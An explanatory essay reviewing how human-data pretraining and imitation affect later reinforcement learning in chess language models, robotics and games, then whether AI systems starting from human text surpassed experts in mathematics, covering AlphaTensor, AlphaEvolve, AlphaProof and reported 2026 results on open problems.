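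*Pretraining in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Locomotion* (2025) tested networks pretrained on data from exploration instead of human data. On two movement tasks, these networks needed 16% and 42% less time to converge than networks with random weights, but their final performance was only 0.4% better on one task and no better on the other.

A closing gap doesn't always mean that RL has taught both models the same things. The test may be too easy, so that both models score near 100%. RL may also make the model with the better start forget useful skills, which closes the gap but may leave both models well below what they could have reached.

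Reinforcement learning can make a network's earlier training look useless by erasing skills before they are needed. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) gave a simulated robot arm four jobs to do in a row: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall. Earlier training, without human data, had already taught the network the last two. After ordinary RL, this network performed almost the same as one that started from scratch. The arm had to master the first two jobs before it could reach the others, and by then the network had lost the skills it started with. The team then added a penalty for changing the network's behavior in situations from the last two jobs. With this penalty, the arm completed the whole sequence 80% of the time, far more often than with either of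 the other networks, which showed that the early skills were still valuable.

### Language models that learn chess

The most thorough measurements of how a human start affects later RL come from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models that read and write only chess moves. Four tokens represent each move: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches and a marker for special cases such as castling. The training copies the three stages used for ordinary language models:

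1. In pretraining, models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, learned to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. The amount of training ranged from about 200 million to 52 billion tokens.
2. In SFT, the models learned from 33,000 puzzles to write out several possible continuations and then commit to one. A model with 200 million weights, pretrained on the human games, had proposed the continuations, and a chess engine had picked the best.
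3. In RL, the models practiced on 62,300 puzzles using GRPO. They earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

For the RL stage, the team chose models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights. They took copies of each model after 8 to 11 different amounts of pretraining, 36 copies in total. Every copy received the same SFT, followed by 1,000 to 5,000 steps of RL. The main test used 1,160 new puzzles at four levels of difficulty.

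### More pretraining, faster gains from RL

Shen and colleagues describe each run with a straight line:

score = f(L) + g · log₁₀(C / C_ref).

L is the pretraining loss, which is lower when the model predicts human games better. C is the computation spent on RL, and C_ref is a reference amount of 10^20 operations. f(L) is the score at that reference amount, and g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL computation.

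On the two harder levels of puzzles, where the models still had room to improve, models with more pretraining tokens gained more from RL, with a correlation of 0.84. If the effect of the human data were fading, the models with less pretraining would have gained more and gradually caught up. In the fitted formula, ten times as many pretraining tokens add between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points to g, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. The gap between two models of the same size, one pretrained on ten times as many tokens as the other, therefore widens by that much with each tenfold increase in RL.

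The models also ranked in nearly the same order by score after RL as they did by pretraining loss, with the lowest loss ranked first. The rank correlation was 0.93 after a small amount of RL and 0.99 after ten thousand times as much, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The formula also predicted runs left out of the fit fairly well, with an error of about 2 percentage points when the team left out one run at a time and about 5 points when they left out all the largest models.

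The lines can't stay straight forever, since no score can exceed 100%. On the easiest puzzles, the larger and better-pretrained models were already close to that limit, so weaker models could catch up there simply because the test was too easy.

For the smallest of the four models, RL went on long enough for progress to start levelling off, so Shen and colleagues could estimate the ceiling that each of its ten runs would reach with unlimited RL. If RL erased the differences between the starting points, the ten ceilings would be about the same. They ranged from 12% to 47%, and better-pretrained copies generally had higher ones. This is the study's most direct evidence that RL doesn't erase those differences, though the ceilings are extrapolations for a very small model.

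The team found a similar pattern in mathematics. They saved 14 copies of a language model with 1 billion weights after 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then gave each copy the same SFT and RL. The copies with more pretraining scored higher after RL and improved faster.

### Dividing the budget

The study also examined how to divide a fixed amount of computation between human games and RL. For the smallest model in the sweep, the share of RL in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With a small budget, starting RL early meant starting from a model so weak that the extra practice didn't make up for it. The fitted formula gives a best RL share of about 20% for the 50-million-weight model and 28% for the 680-million-weight model.

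The amount of human data needed can grow even as RL takes a larger share of the computation. Suppose total computation grows from 10 units to 100 and the best share for RL rises from 20% to 28%. The computation left for the earlier stages still grows from 8 units to 72. In the fitted formula, the best number of human tokens kept growing with pretraining computation, at about the usual rate for language models.

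The best division also depends on the measure, and these shares are for pass@1. For pass@16, RL did little for the three larger models and sometimes lowered their scores slightly, so more pretraining was often a better use of the same computation.

### Moves that were almost absent before RL

Starting from human data could also limit a model by giving good but unusual moves very little probability. Shen and colleagues tested whether RL can recover such moves by comparing the move probabilities of one model, with 50 million weights, before and after RL.

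On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder ones, it more often raised a correct move with a probability below 5% into the top three, which the team calls tail discovery. In one very hard puzzle, the pretrained model assigned about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. SFT spread the probability over many moves, and 750 steps of RL then made the right move the most likely.

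RL also made some mistakes more likely. On hard puzzles, it more often strengthened the model's top-ranked wrong move while the correct move stayed outside the top three. This helps explain why pass@16 hardly improved.

Each training group contained eight attempts, so a move with a probability just under 5% would appear in about one group out of three. The finding shows that RL can promote moves the model seldom chose, but not that it can find moves the model would practically never try. This fits the earlier evidence on sharpening, where RL needed at least occasional successes to learn from.

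RL slowly moved the model away from its starting policy, but much of the original pattern of move probabilities remained. If RL only sharpened the starting policy, the new probability of each move would be proportional to the old one raised to some fixed power. This rule accounted for 68% of the variation in the logarithms of the new probabilities after 50 steps and 56% after 750.

### No chess model skipped pretraining

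All 36 combinations began with human games because Shen and colleagues think RL from random weights is still impractical for language-model reasoning. Their study only compares different amounts of human data, so it can't show what a model would achieve with none.

Shen and colleagues' models practiced on puzzles with an all-or-nothing reward. The low ceilings come from this training method, not from chess itself, since AlphaZero got past them by learning from whole games against itself and searching ahead. A model with little pretraining could stay weak under the puzzle method and still do well under another.

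It is also unclear whether the pretraining data had to come from humans. These models never see a board, so they must infer the position of the pieces from the list of moves. Pretraining teaches them to do this and to play legal moves. Games between computer programs could presumably teach both skills. Someone would have to pretrain the same models on an equal number of computer games to find out whether human play adds anything beyond these skills.

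### Robot grasping: better on average, worse on some objects

A chess score is an average over many puzzles, so it can rise while some skills disappear. *Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies using Human Demonstrations* (Unni Krishnan, Rengarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a simulated robot hand. The policy receives 128 points on an object's surface and chooses where to place two fingers and from what angle to approach.

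The policy first learned by imitating grasps proposed by an existing program, Contact-GraspNet, rather than human grasps. RL then improved it over about 614,000 attempts, with a reward based mainly on lifting the object. During this training, the team collected 600 cases that the policy kept failing, each a particular object in a particular position. The final policies from three RL runs then tried each case twice. The 153 cases with at most one success across the six attempts became the "hard cases".

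One of the researchers put on a virtual-reality headset and picked up objects from about half of these cases by hand. This took 32 minutes and produced 58 demonstrations that also worked with the robot's fingers. The team held out the other 71 cases. They then repeated RL from the same imitation-trained model, adding practice on the demonstrated cases and a reward for copying the human finger positions. That reward faded to zero about a quarter of the way through training.

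| Training | New objects, flat | New objects, tilted | Demonstrated hard cases | Hidden hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 58.6% | 62.7% | 37.3% | 33.1% |
| Imitation, then RL | 83.1% | 80.2% | 24.0% | 23.2% |
| Imitation, then RL with demonstrations | 85.2% | 80.9% | 45.2% | 33.6% |

Compared with the imitation start, RL alone raised success on new objects by about 20 percentage points but lowered it on the hidden hard cases by 9.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 18.8). With demonstrations, success on the hidden cases was 10.3 points higher than with RL alone (4.5 to 16.2). This was only 0.5 points above the imitation start (−8.9 to +9.9), so the demonstrations preserved an existing ability without measurably improving it.

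RL can cause such a loss because it maximizes the average reward. If hard cases made up 5% of attempts, a change that lost 10 points on them and gained 20 points on the rest would still raise the average by 18.5 points. More training of the same kind might not undo the loss.

However, the team's choice of hard cases exaggerates the loss, because they picked cases that the RL policies had failed, and some of those failures were bad luck. To check this, they trained another policy with RL alone, whose results weren't used to select the cases. It succeeded on 26.1% of attempts at the hidden cases, which cuts the loss to 7 points. On the hidden and demonstrated cases together, it succeeded about 24% of the time, compared with 35% for the imitation start. Bad luck therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole loss, although this check used only one run.

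The benefit of the demonstrations is also hard to attribute to the person who gave them. Compared with RL alone, the new training added more practice on the hard cases as well as human grasps. Human grasps solved 58 of the 82 cases shown to the demonstrator, but a random search with 32 tries per case solved 54, and Contact-GraspNet's 40 best suggestions solved 56. Grasps found by machine might have preserved the skills almost as well. There was also no improvement when a simulated robot arm sorted hard objects into bins. The policy trained with demonstrations sorted 28 of 60, and the one without them sorted 32.

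On new objects, the demonstrations made no detectable difference, so a researcher who looked only at average success would conclude that their effect had disappeared. Even on the demonstrated cases, the effect shrank as RL continued, with success falling from 52.5% early in training to 45.2% at the end.

### How RL overwrites imitated behavior

In a small simulated task, imitation gave an agent a good start, but the agent lost almost all of that early skill before it learned to do well again. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, used a grid world in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door, put down the key and pick up a box in the next room. The demonstrations came from a program written by a language model. They made the program worse by replacing one or two of its skills, such as walking to the door, with random actions.

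The agent's network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each action, training moves the estimate toward

r + 0.99 · (the highest Q in the next situation),

where r is the reward just received. The agent gets a reward only when it completes the task.

At first the agent copied the program and earned fairly high returns. Between 500,000 and 1 million steps, its returns fell almost to zero. They then rose again and, with one skill damaged, reached roughly 0.4 to 0.7 by 2 million steps. An agent that started without help stayed near zero throughout.

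Kadkol and Wong explain that RL overwrote the copied behavior before the agent had learned to make up for the damaged skill. The update rule shows how this can happen. Imitation had trained the network only on the actions the program took, so its estimates for all other actions were unreliable. Almost no steps brought a reward, so most updates moved one estimate toward another, and there were few real successes to correct the estimates. An update for one situation also changes the estimates for others, because they share weights. If another action's estimate rises above that of the copied action, the agent switches to that action, and one wrong choice can lose the whole reward.

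They avoided the collapse by having the network learn from the program how promising each situation was, with every action in a situation starting at the same estimate. The agent began with returns near zero because it had no preferred actions, but in most cases with one damaged skill it reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps. Knowing which situations lead to success was more useful here than having actions to copy. This version and the one that collapsed got the same occasional suggestions from the program during RL, so those can't explain the difference.

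In another test, the effect of a poor start depended on the difficulty of the task. Kadkol and Wong wrote three programs of different quality and trained agents to imitate each one. On two easy tasks, the agents ended at similar levels regardless of which program they had copied. On the key-and-box task, the agent that had copied the worst program levelled off near 0.1, while the others kept improving.

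Forgetting can be harder to reverse when the agent rarely reaches situations that require the old skill. Wołczyk and colleagues studied this in NetHack, a game set in a dungeon with many levels. Their network had learned to imitate a strong game-playing program and scored about 5,000 points, but it seldom got past the first level. During ordinary RL it therefore practiced mostly on that level, its play deeper in the dungeon got worse, and its score fell. When the team added a penalty for moving away from the imitated policy, as AlphaStar's developers had, the score rose to more than 10,000.

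The right way to protect an old policy depends on where that policy is useful. In NetHack, the penalty for departing from the old policy applied in the situations the agent was currently visiting. The same penalty failed on the robot arm's sequence of jobs because it also made the network copy its old behavior on the first two jobs, which the network had never learned. For the robot arm, the team applied the penalty only to situations from the jobs the network already knew.

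### A mathematical model of the three stages

Experiments stop after a limited amount of RL, but if a model is simple enough, the result of unlimited training can be worked out mathematically. Nishil Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) built such a model, with three training stages, in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*. In pretraining, a network finds the directions in which its input data vary most and keeps only those. A student network then uses the compressed data to make a series of T yes-or-no decisions. In SFT, the student receives a correction for each wrong decision, although some of the labels are wrong. In RL, it gets a reward only if all T decisions are right.

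A student that guesses at random almost never earns a reward, as in the first section's 20-step example, so RL makes almost no progress for a long time. SFT shortens this period by making each decision more accurate. The team saw the same effect when a language model with 1 billion weights practiced school math problems. Without SFT, its rewards stayed near zero at first, while copies that had received SFT improved sooner.

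In this model, longer SFT also lowered the error that RL eventually reached, even with unlimited RL, although each extra amount of SFT helped less than the one before. Patel and colleagues obtained this result with the overall size of the student's weights fixed and the learning rate always set to improve accuracy fastest at that moment. Ordinary training meets neither condition exactly, so the result shows that the starting point can have a permanent effect, not that it usually does.

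In the model, the final error falls in proportion to 1/√α, where α is the number of pretraining examples per input dimension, so four times the pretraining data halves the error. Pretraining has a permanent effect because the model freezes the compressed representation afterward, so no later stage can recover useful information that pretraining discarded. RL on a real language model can usually change every weight, so the effect of its pretraining might still disappear.

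The model also implies a different split of the budget between SFT and RL than the chess study does. In the model, the best share for RL first rises with the total budget and then falls, because longer SFT lowers the error that RL can reach. Wrong labels in SFT shift the best split toward RL. The chess study kept SFT the same in every run, so it could not have detected this trade-off.

### When early training does lasting damage

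Forgetting removes the benefit of a good start, but early training could also leave a network worse off than starting from random weights. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) compared language models trained on English text and then Python code with models trained on Python alone. In some cases the models trained on English first did worse, an effect the researchers called ossification.

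Training on English text first helped a lot when there was little Python to learn from. A model with 40 million weights that was trained on English and then on 300,000 characters of Python did as well as one trained only on Python, with about a thousand times as much of it. When Python was plentiful, the smallest models, which had about 1 million weights, ended up worse if they began with English than if they began from scratch. Those that began with English didn't catch up even with 10 or 100 times the code that a model of that size needs to get close to its best performance.

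Hernandez and colleagues suggest that pretraining can leave the weights in a state that later training has trouble undoing. They didn't check whether different training settings would fix the problem, and they note that large models might behave differently. A later paper, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), reports this ossification in models pretrained on repeated data. Repeated tokens had to make up 90% of the training to make a model perform like one 1.6 times smaller.

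Human data can do harm through ossification even when nothing in the data is wrong. For example, learning English text first made the smallest models worse at Python. Ossification might also have held back AlphaGo Master and the original OpenAI Five agent, both of which carried over old weights. However, both experiments on ossification used ordinary next-token training, so they don't show that it occurs in RL.

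The chess models showed no sign that human pretraining harmed them. At every size, models pretrained on more human games generally did better after RL. The study didn't include a model trained from scratch, however, so it can't rule out that human pretraining did some damage to all of them.

Demonstrations can also leave a policy dependent on a narrow set of situations. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares OmniReset, which trains robots from many different starting positions without demonstrations, with methods that use them. When the researchers pushed objects out of place, even small disturbances quickly lowered the success of the demonstration-based methods, while large ones hardly affected OmniReset. This suggests that broad practice prepares a robot better than a few recorded demonstrations, though the benefit may come more from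 the variety of starting positions than from the absence of demonstrations.

### When the start fades and when it lasts

The evidence that RL erases the effect of a model's starting point is strongest for SFT on models that are already capable. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), two versions of a language model scored 6.6 percentage points apart on the 2024 AIME after SFT, but 1.6 points apart after the same kind of RL. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that the benefit of SFT before RL shrank as the underlying model got stronger. For a model with 7 billion weights that handles both images and text, the benefit was less than 1%.

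In other experiments, the advantage from earlier training lasted through RL. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) gave identical RL to agents with different kinds of earlier training. In simulated household tasks, the gap between them grew during RL. In other tasks it sometimes narrowed, but their ranking never reversed, and agents that skipped the earlier stage did worst on every task. In *Player-1* (2026), a Minecraft agent that went straight from a base model to RL stopped improving at 17% success, while one that first learned from demonstrations reached 52%.

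A robot version of the tabletop game Klask shows that the reward can determine which of these patterns appears. Each player moves a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the opponent's goal, and loses if the peg falls into their own. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained simulated players starting from either random weights or weights learned by imitation, with each of two rewards, and repeated every combination five times.

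When the player was rewarded only for goals, imitation reduced the share of games in which its own peg fell into the goal from 34% to 13%, but this difference was not statistically clear because two of the five random starts did very badly and the other three did fairly well. Imitation also made games 38 steps longer on average, a statistically clear difference (95% confidence interval 2 to 75). When the player was also rewarded for useful steps, such as moving the ball toward the opponent's goal, the two starts ended up performing about equally. An early comparison with one run of each had suggested that imitation did harm under this reward, but the effect disappeared with more runs and a different opponent. A single comparison like the one between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero could mislead in the same way.

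RL is therefore likely to erase the effect of a human start when the agent can learn the same things from rewards. This learning is easiest when the agent already succeeds often enough to learn from its successes, or when a designer rewards partial progress. It is harder when the useful skills apply to situations the agent seldom reaches, or to cases too rare to affect the average reward.

Dwarkesh Patel's claim concerns far more RL than any of these experiments used. The chess formula covers up to about 10^20 operations, roughly 1/700 of what OpenAI Five used. The value of human pretraining grew over that range, but the trend could reverse at a larger scale. Shen and colleagues could test this by continuing RL on the larger chess models until they stop improving, which they estimate would take about ten times as much computation per run.

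## Mathematics: can a system that starts from human text pass human experts?

People often argue that human data holds AI systems back because a system trained to copy people can at best equal them. Mathematics is a good place to test this ceiling argument, because no person is known to have solved its open problems, and a computer can check a formal proof regardless of who or what wrote it.

### Why an imitator might be limited to its teachers' level

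Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, put the argument in mathematical form. Suppose k experts, f₁ to f_k, label every situation equally often. A network that imitates them perfectly learns their average,

f̄(a | s) = (1/k) Σ f_i(a | s).

If the network chooses actions with these probabilities, its expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, so it can't exceed the best expert's. For example, a network that imitates three chess players who find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time will find it 40% of the time, even if it is made larger or trained on more data.

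The proof is sound, but it assumes that the system chooses each action as often as the experts did, that all experts contribute equally in every situation, and that imitation is the only training. Real systems can break all of these assumptions.

### Averaging out mistakes

Language models have a temperature setting, τ, which usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of players choose the best move in a position and the rest split evenly between two different mistakes. At τ = 1, a model that imitates them also finds the best move 40% of the time. At τ = 0.1 it does so 90% of the time, and close to zero it practically always does. A low temperature works like a vote in which the most common move wins, so the model can play better than every player it imitates if they make different mistakes. But if 60% of the players make the same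 mistake, the model will make it practically every time at a low temperature.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with small language models trained on the moves of human chess games from Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of roughly 1,500, well above any player in their training data. The third did not exceed 1,500.

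The researchers think the third model's training games were not varied enough. In common positions, the players in its data differed less in their choices than those in the weaker groups. Voting removes random mistakes, which may be much of what separates a player rated 1,000 from one rated 1,500. But most 1,500 players also don't understand some things that 2,000 players do, and a vote among them can't supply that understanding.

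This experiment therefore disproves the strictest form of the ceiling argument, but only at the level of amateur chess. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors does not show that a model can devise solutions beyond those of human experts. For example, if every mathematician had failed to solve a problem, a majority vote among their answers would not solve it.

### Combining knowledge and using more computation

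*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the averaging effect skill denoising and distinguishes it from skill selection and skill generalization. Selection is possible because people mostly write about what they know. A model that imitates chemists on chemistry and lawyers on law could outscore every one of them on a test of both subjects. Generalization combines pieces of knowledge that no single person has all of. If one mathematician publishes a technique and another, in a distant field, describes a problem it would solve, a model that learned from both may make the connection. Abreu and colleagues studied these effects with simulated experts who each knew part of a network of facts, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data helped a model surpass its sources.

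Human text also records things that its writers did not understand. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s without discovering the laws behind them. A model trained to predict Brahe's next entry for Mars would do better if it worked out those laws, so training would favor learning them even though Brahe never did.

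The example shows that this is possible, but it doesn't show that ordinary training achieves it. The essay itself mentions studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Even a model that had learned the laws would still be trained to write what Brahe wrote, including his measurement errors. Something else, such as a reward for accurate predictions, might be needed to make the model apply those laws.

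A model can also pass human experts by using computation to make many more attempts than they could. As with pass@k, a model that proves a difficult theorem in 1% of its attempts will almost certainly prove it at least once in 500, and a program can pick out the correct proof. A mathematician who needed six months for each attempt would take 250 years to make 500 attempts.

With reinforcement learning (RL), a system that starts from human data can learn by more than imitation. AlphaGo Master started from human data and then passed the best professionals through RL, but Go has fixed rules and a winner at the end of every game. Research mathematics is a harder test because a model must often find ideas that aren't in the large existing literature.

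### Matrix multiplication: small schemes and the exponent

AI systems trained in very different ways have worked on matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the standard method of multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices uses eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven, but more additions.

That small saving grows with the size of the matrices, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, explains, because the trick can be repeated. Cut two large matrices into quarters, treat each quarter as a single entry, and use Strassen's method to combine them. This takes seven multiplications of smaller matrices, and the same trick works on each of those. Doubling the size of the matrices then multiplies the work by about 7 instead of 8, so the number of operations grows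 in proportion to n^2.81 instead of n³. In general, a scheme for m-by-m matrices that uses r multiplications gives an exponent of

log r / log m.

Researchers have therefore worked on two problems. One is to find the fewest multiplications needed for a particular small size, such as 4-by-4. The other is to find ω, the smallest exponent that any method can approach as matrices grow without limit. Progress on small schemes has done little to improve the bounds on ω, because the best bounds come from theoretical constructions that are only efficient for enormous matrices.

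| Result | Multiplications | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook method, 2-by-2 | 8 | 3 |
| Strassen, 2-by-2 (1969) | 7 | 2.807 |
| AlphaTensor, 4-by-4, for arithmetic modulo 2 (2022) | 47 | 2.777 |
| AlphaEvolve, 4-by-4, for complex numbers (2025) | 48 | 2.792 |
| Best upper bound on ω before the AI results (2024) | No small scheme | 2.371 |
| OpenAI's exact value of ω (2026) | No small scheme | 2.25 |

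DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for schemes to multiply small matrices and learned without human examples. It treated the search as a single-player game. For 4-by-4 matrices, the starting position is a 16-by-16-by-16 block of numbers that describes which entries must be multiplied and added. Each move chooses one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the block. The player wins when every number is zero, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications in the scheme. With five allowed values for each coefficient, there are about 10^33 possible moves at each turn.

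Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaTensor combined a network with a tree search and learned from its own games. It lost a point for every move, and it lost more points for an unfinished game based on an estimate of how much was left to do, which gave it some credit for partial progress. It also learned from demonstrations made by a program rather than a person. The program picked random moves and added up their contributions to create a starting position that those moves would solve. This was an easy way to produce solved examples of a hard problem.

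AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's scheme for multiplying matrices and found better ones for several matrix sizes. Applying Strassen's scheme twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices using 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a scheme that needs 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. People gave AlphaTensor the rules, the reward, the network design and the allowed coefficients, but no human algorithms to copy.

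Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve starts with far more human knowledge. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. Gemini language models, pretrained on human text and code, read some of the best programs so far and propose changes. The scoring program tests each new version, and AlphaEvolve keeps the better ones for the models to build on. The models' weights don't change during this process, so the programs improve through repeated selection rather than further training.

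For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve started from a standard numerical search procedure and rewrote it until the procedure found better schemes. One of them multiplies 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 scalar multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method applied twice. In total, AlphaEvolve improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes.

The two systems show that people can find new small schemes with machine learning, whether or not the learning starts from human data. They don't show which starting point is better, because AlphaEvolve came more than two years later and used different models, a different search method and a different amount of computation.

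**The exact exponent.** OpenAI's result in autumn 2026 concerned ω itself. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how it came in two parts. A preprint released on 2 October proved that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable over the complex numbers, drawing on a theory of Strassen's and on how polynomial multiplication behaves within it. Several researchers then proved the upper bound in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm.

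On 24 November OpenAI released the proof that no method can do better. It shows that a faster method could be used to repeatedly compress a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows. OpenAI also formalized the value of the exponent in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The new theorem has almost no bearing on schemes for small matrices. Under its bound for fixed sizes, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 4-by-4 matrices this comes to 12, so the bound can't settle whether 48 is the best possible.

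Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2, so the lower bound is strong evidence that a model can do more than repeat what its sources believe. OpenAI's models take prompts and write mathematical papers in English, so this one must have learned from human text, and its proof used human theory. But the system's training is largely secret, so nobody outside the company can say how much RL contributed. Faisal reports only that the October result came from an unnamed internal model.

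### AlphaProof: human problems, machine proofs

Much more is public about AlphaProof, which DeepMind introduced in 2024 and later described in *Nature*. It writes proofs in Lean, so it receives a reliable reward without a human judge. DeepMind trained it in stages:

1. A network with about 3 billion weights learned to predict roughly 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. It then learned by imitation from about 300,000 individual proof steps, taken from Mathlib, a large library of proofs that people have written in Lean.
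3. A separate language model translated about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced many versions of each, about 80 million in total.
4. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of these statements. Lean checked the results, and the network trained on the successes.

AlphaProof could tolerate bad translations because it could disprove statements as well as prove them. If the translator drops a condition and makes a true statement false, a disproof is still correct mathematics, and AlphaProof can learn from it.

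For especially hard problems, AlphaProof continued to learn during the test. It generated many variations of each problem, such as special cases and simplified versions, and practiced on them until it could solve the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A companion system solved a fourth, and the combined score matched that of a silver medalist. Some solutions took up to three days, while the students had nine hours for the whole contest.

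People gave AlphaProof its text, example proofs, and problems, along with Lean and its library of established results. They also translated the Olympiad problems by hand. AlphaProof itself found solutions to the millions of formal statements used for reinforcement learning.

The human problems took the place of the opponent that a system trains against in games. Theorem proving has no opponent that improves along with the learner, so in earlier work on formal proofs, OpenAI used a collection of problem statements of varied difficulty.

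AlphaProof uses methods from AlphaZero, but it is more like the first AlphaGo because it imitated people before it learned from its own attempts. DeepMind hasn't reported a version that began with random weights, so we can't tell from AlphaProof whether the human proofs were necessary or how long their influence lasted.

### Open problems in 2026

General language models soon caught up with this specialized system. In July 2025, several solved five of the six Olympiad problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls this the tipping point for mathematicians' interest in AI. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* attributes OpenAI's result to general-purpose RL and more computation per problem rather than special mathematical tools.

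Within a year, AI systems went from solving olympiad problems, which have known solutions, to solving open problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the start of this shift to May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known question in geometry. In August, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten more open problems. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 (quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

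The largest release came on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI's model had attempted. The papers solve 63% of the 372 problems completely and special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), so people did little to guide the model once they had chosen a problem.

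*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

Only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which can sometimes come from a fast search with little insight. Counterexamples made up a quarter of human results over the past decade, and 21% of the results in OpenAI's October release.

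### New results from familiar methods

Several of the proofs fit the idea of combining knowledge that no one person had put together. One October paper shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians could previously rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

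In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer called the model's solutions to two problems "deeply creative". He considered the problems as far apart as problems could be, and he recognized a favorite technique of his in the solutions. The technique replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field, and the model had also used two papers that built on it.

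Human data was plainly useful here, since the model applied tools that people had invented, but it also went beyond the people who invented them. In other cases the model did not take the usual approach. For example, mathematicians had hoped to define the whole numbers within the fractions in a particular way, which would show that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Nobody managed to find such a definition, and the model's proof does not need one.

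It can be hard to tell how recent the human work behind an AI proof is. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal system. But the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year and had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Buckmaster says he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions and got no answer, according to a quotation in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

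OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had looked at the pair's private data. According to Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026), the company also said it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. There is no evidence that the pair's drafts contributed to the proof, but the case shows why outsiders can't measure the role of human data in a system whose training is secret.

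### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of the year combined human and machine work more openly. The Riemann hypothesis is the 1859 conjecture that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's Claude models. By his account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might fit together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

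The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams says is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day. The system was an internal version of Claude. The accounts of the proof do not describe how it was trained, but Claude is a language model, so its training started with human text.

Although this proof is famous, it is limited evidence against a ceiling on its own, because an expert steered the search. Months earlier, another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had also shared a 900-page draft proof written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it, but if it is correct, a person reached the same result independently. The hundreds of October results are better evidence of what the models can do by themselves, because most needed only a prompt.

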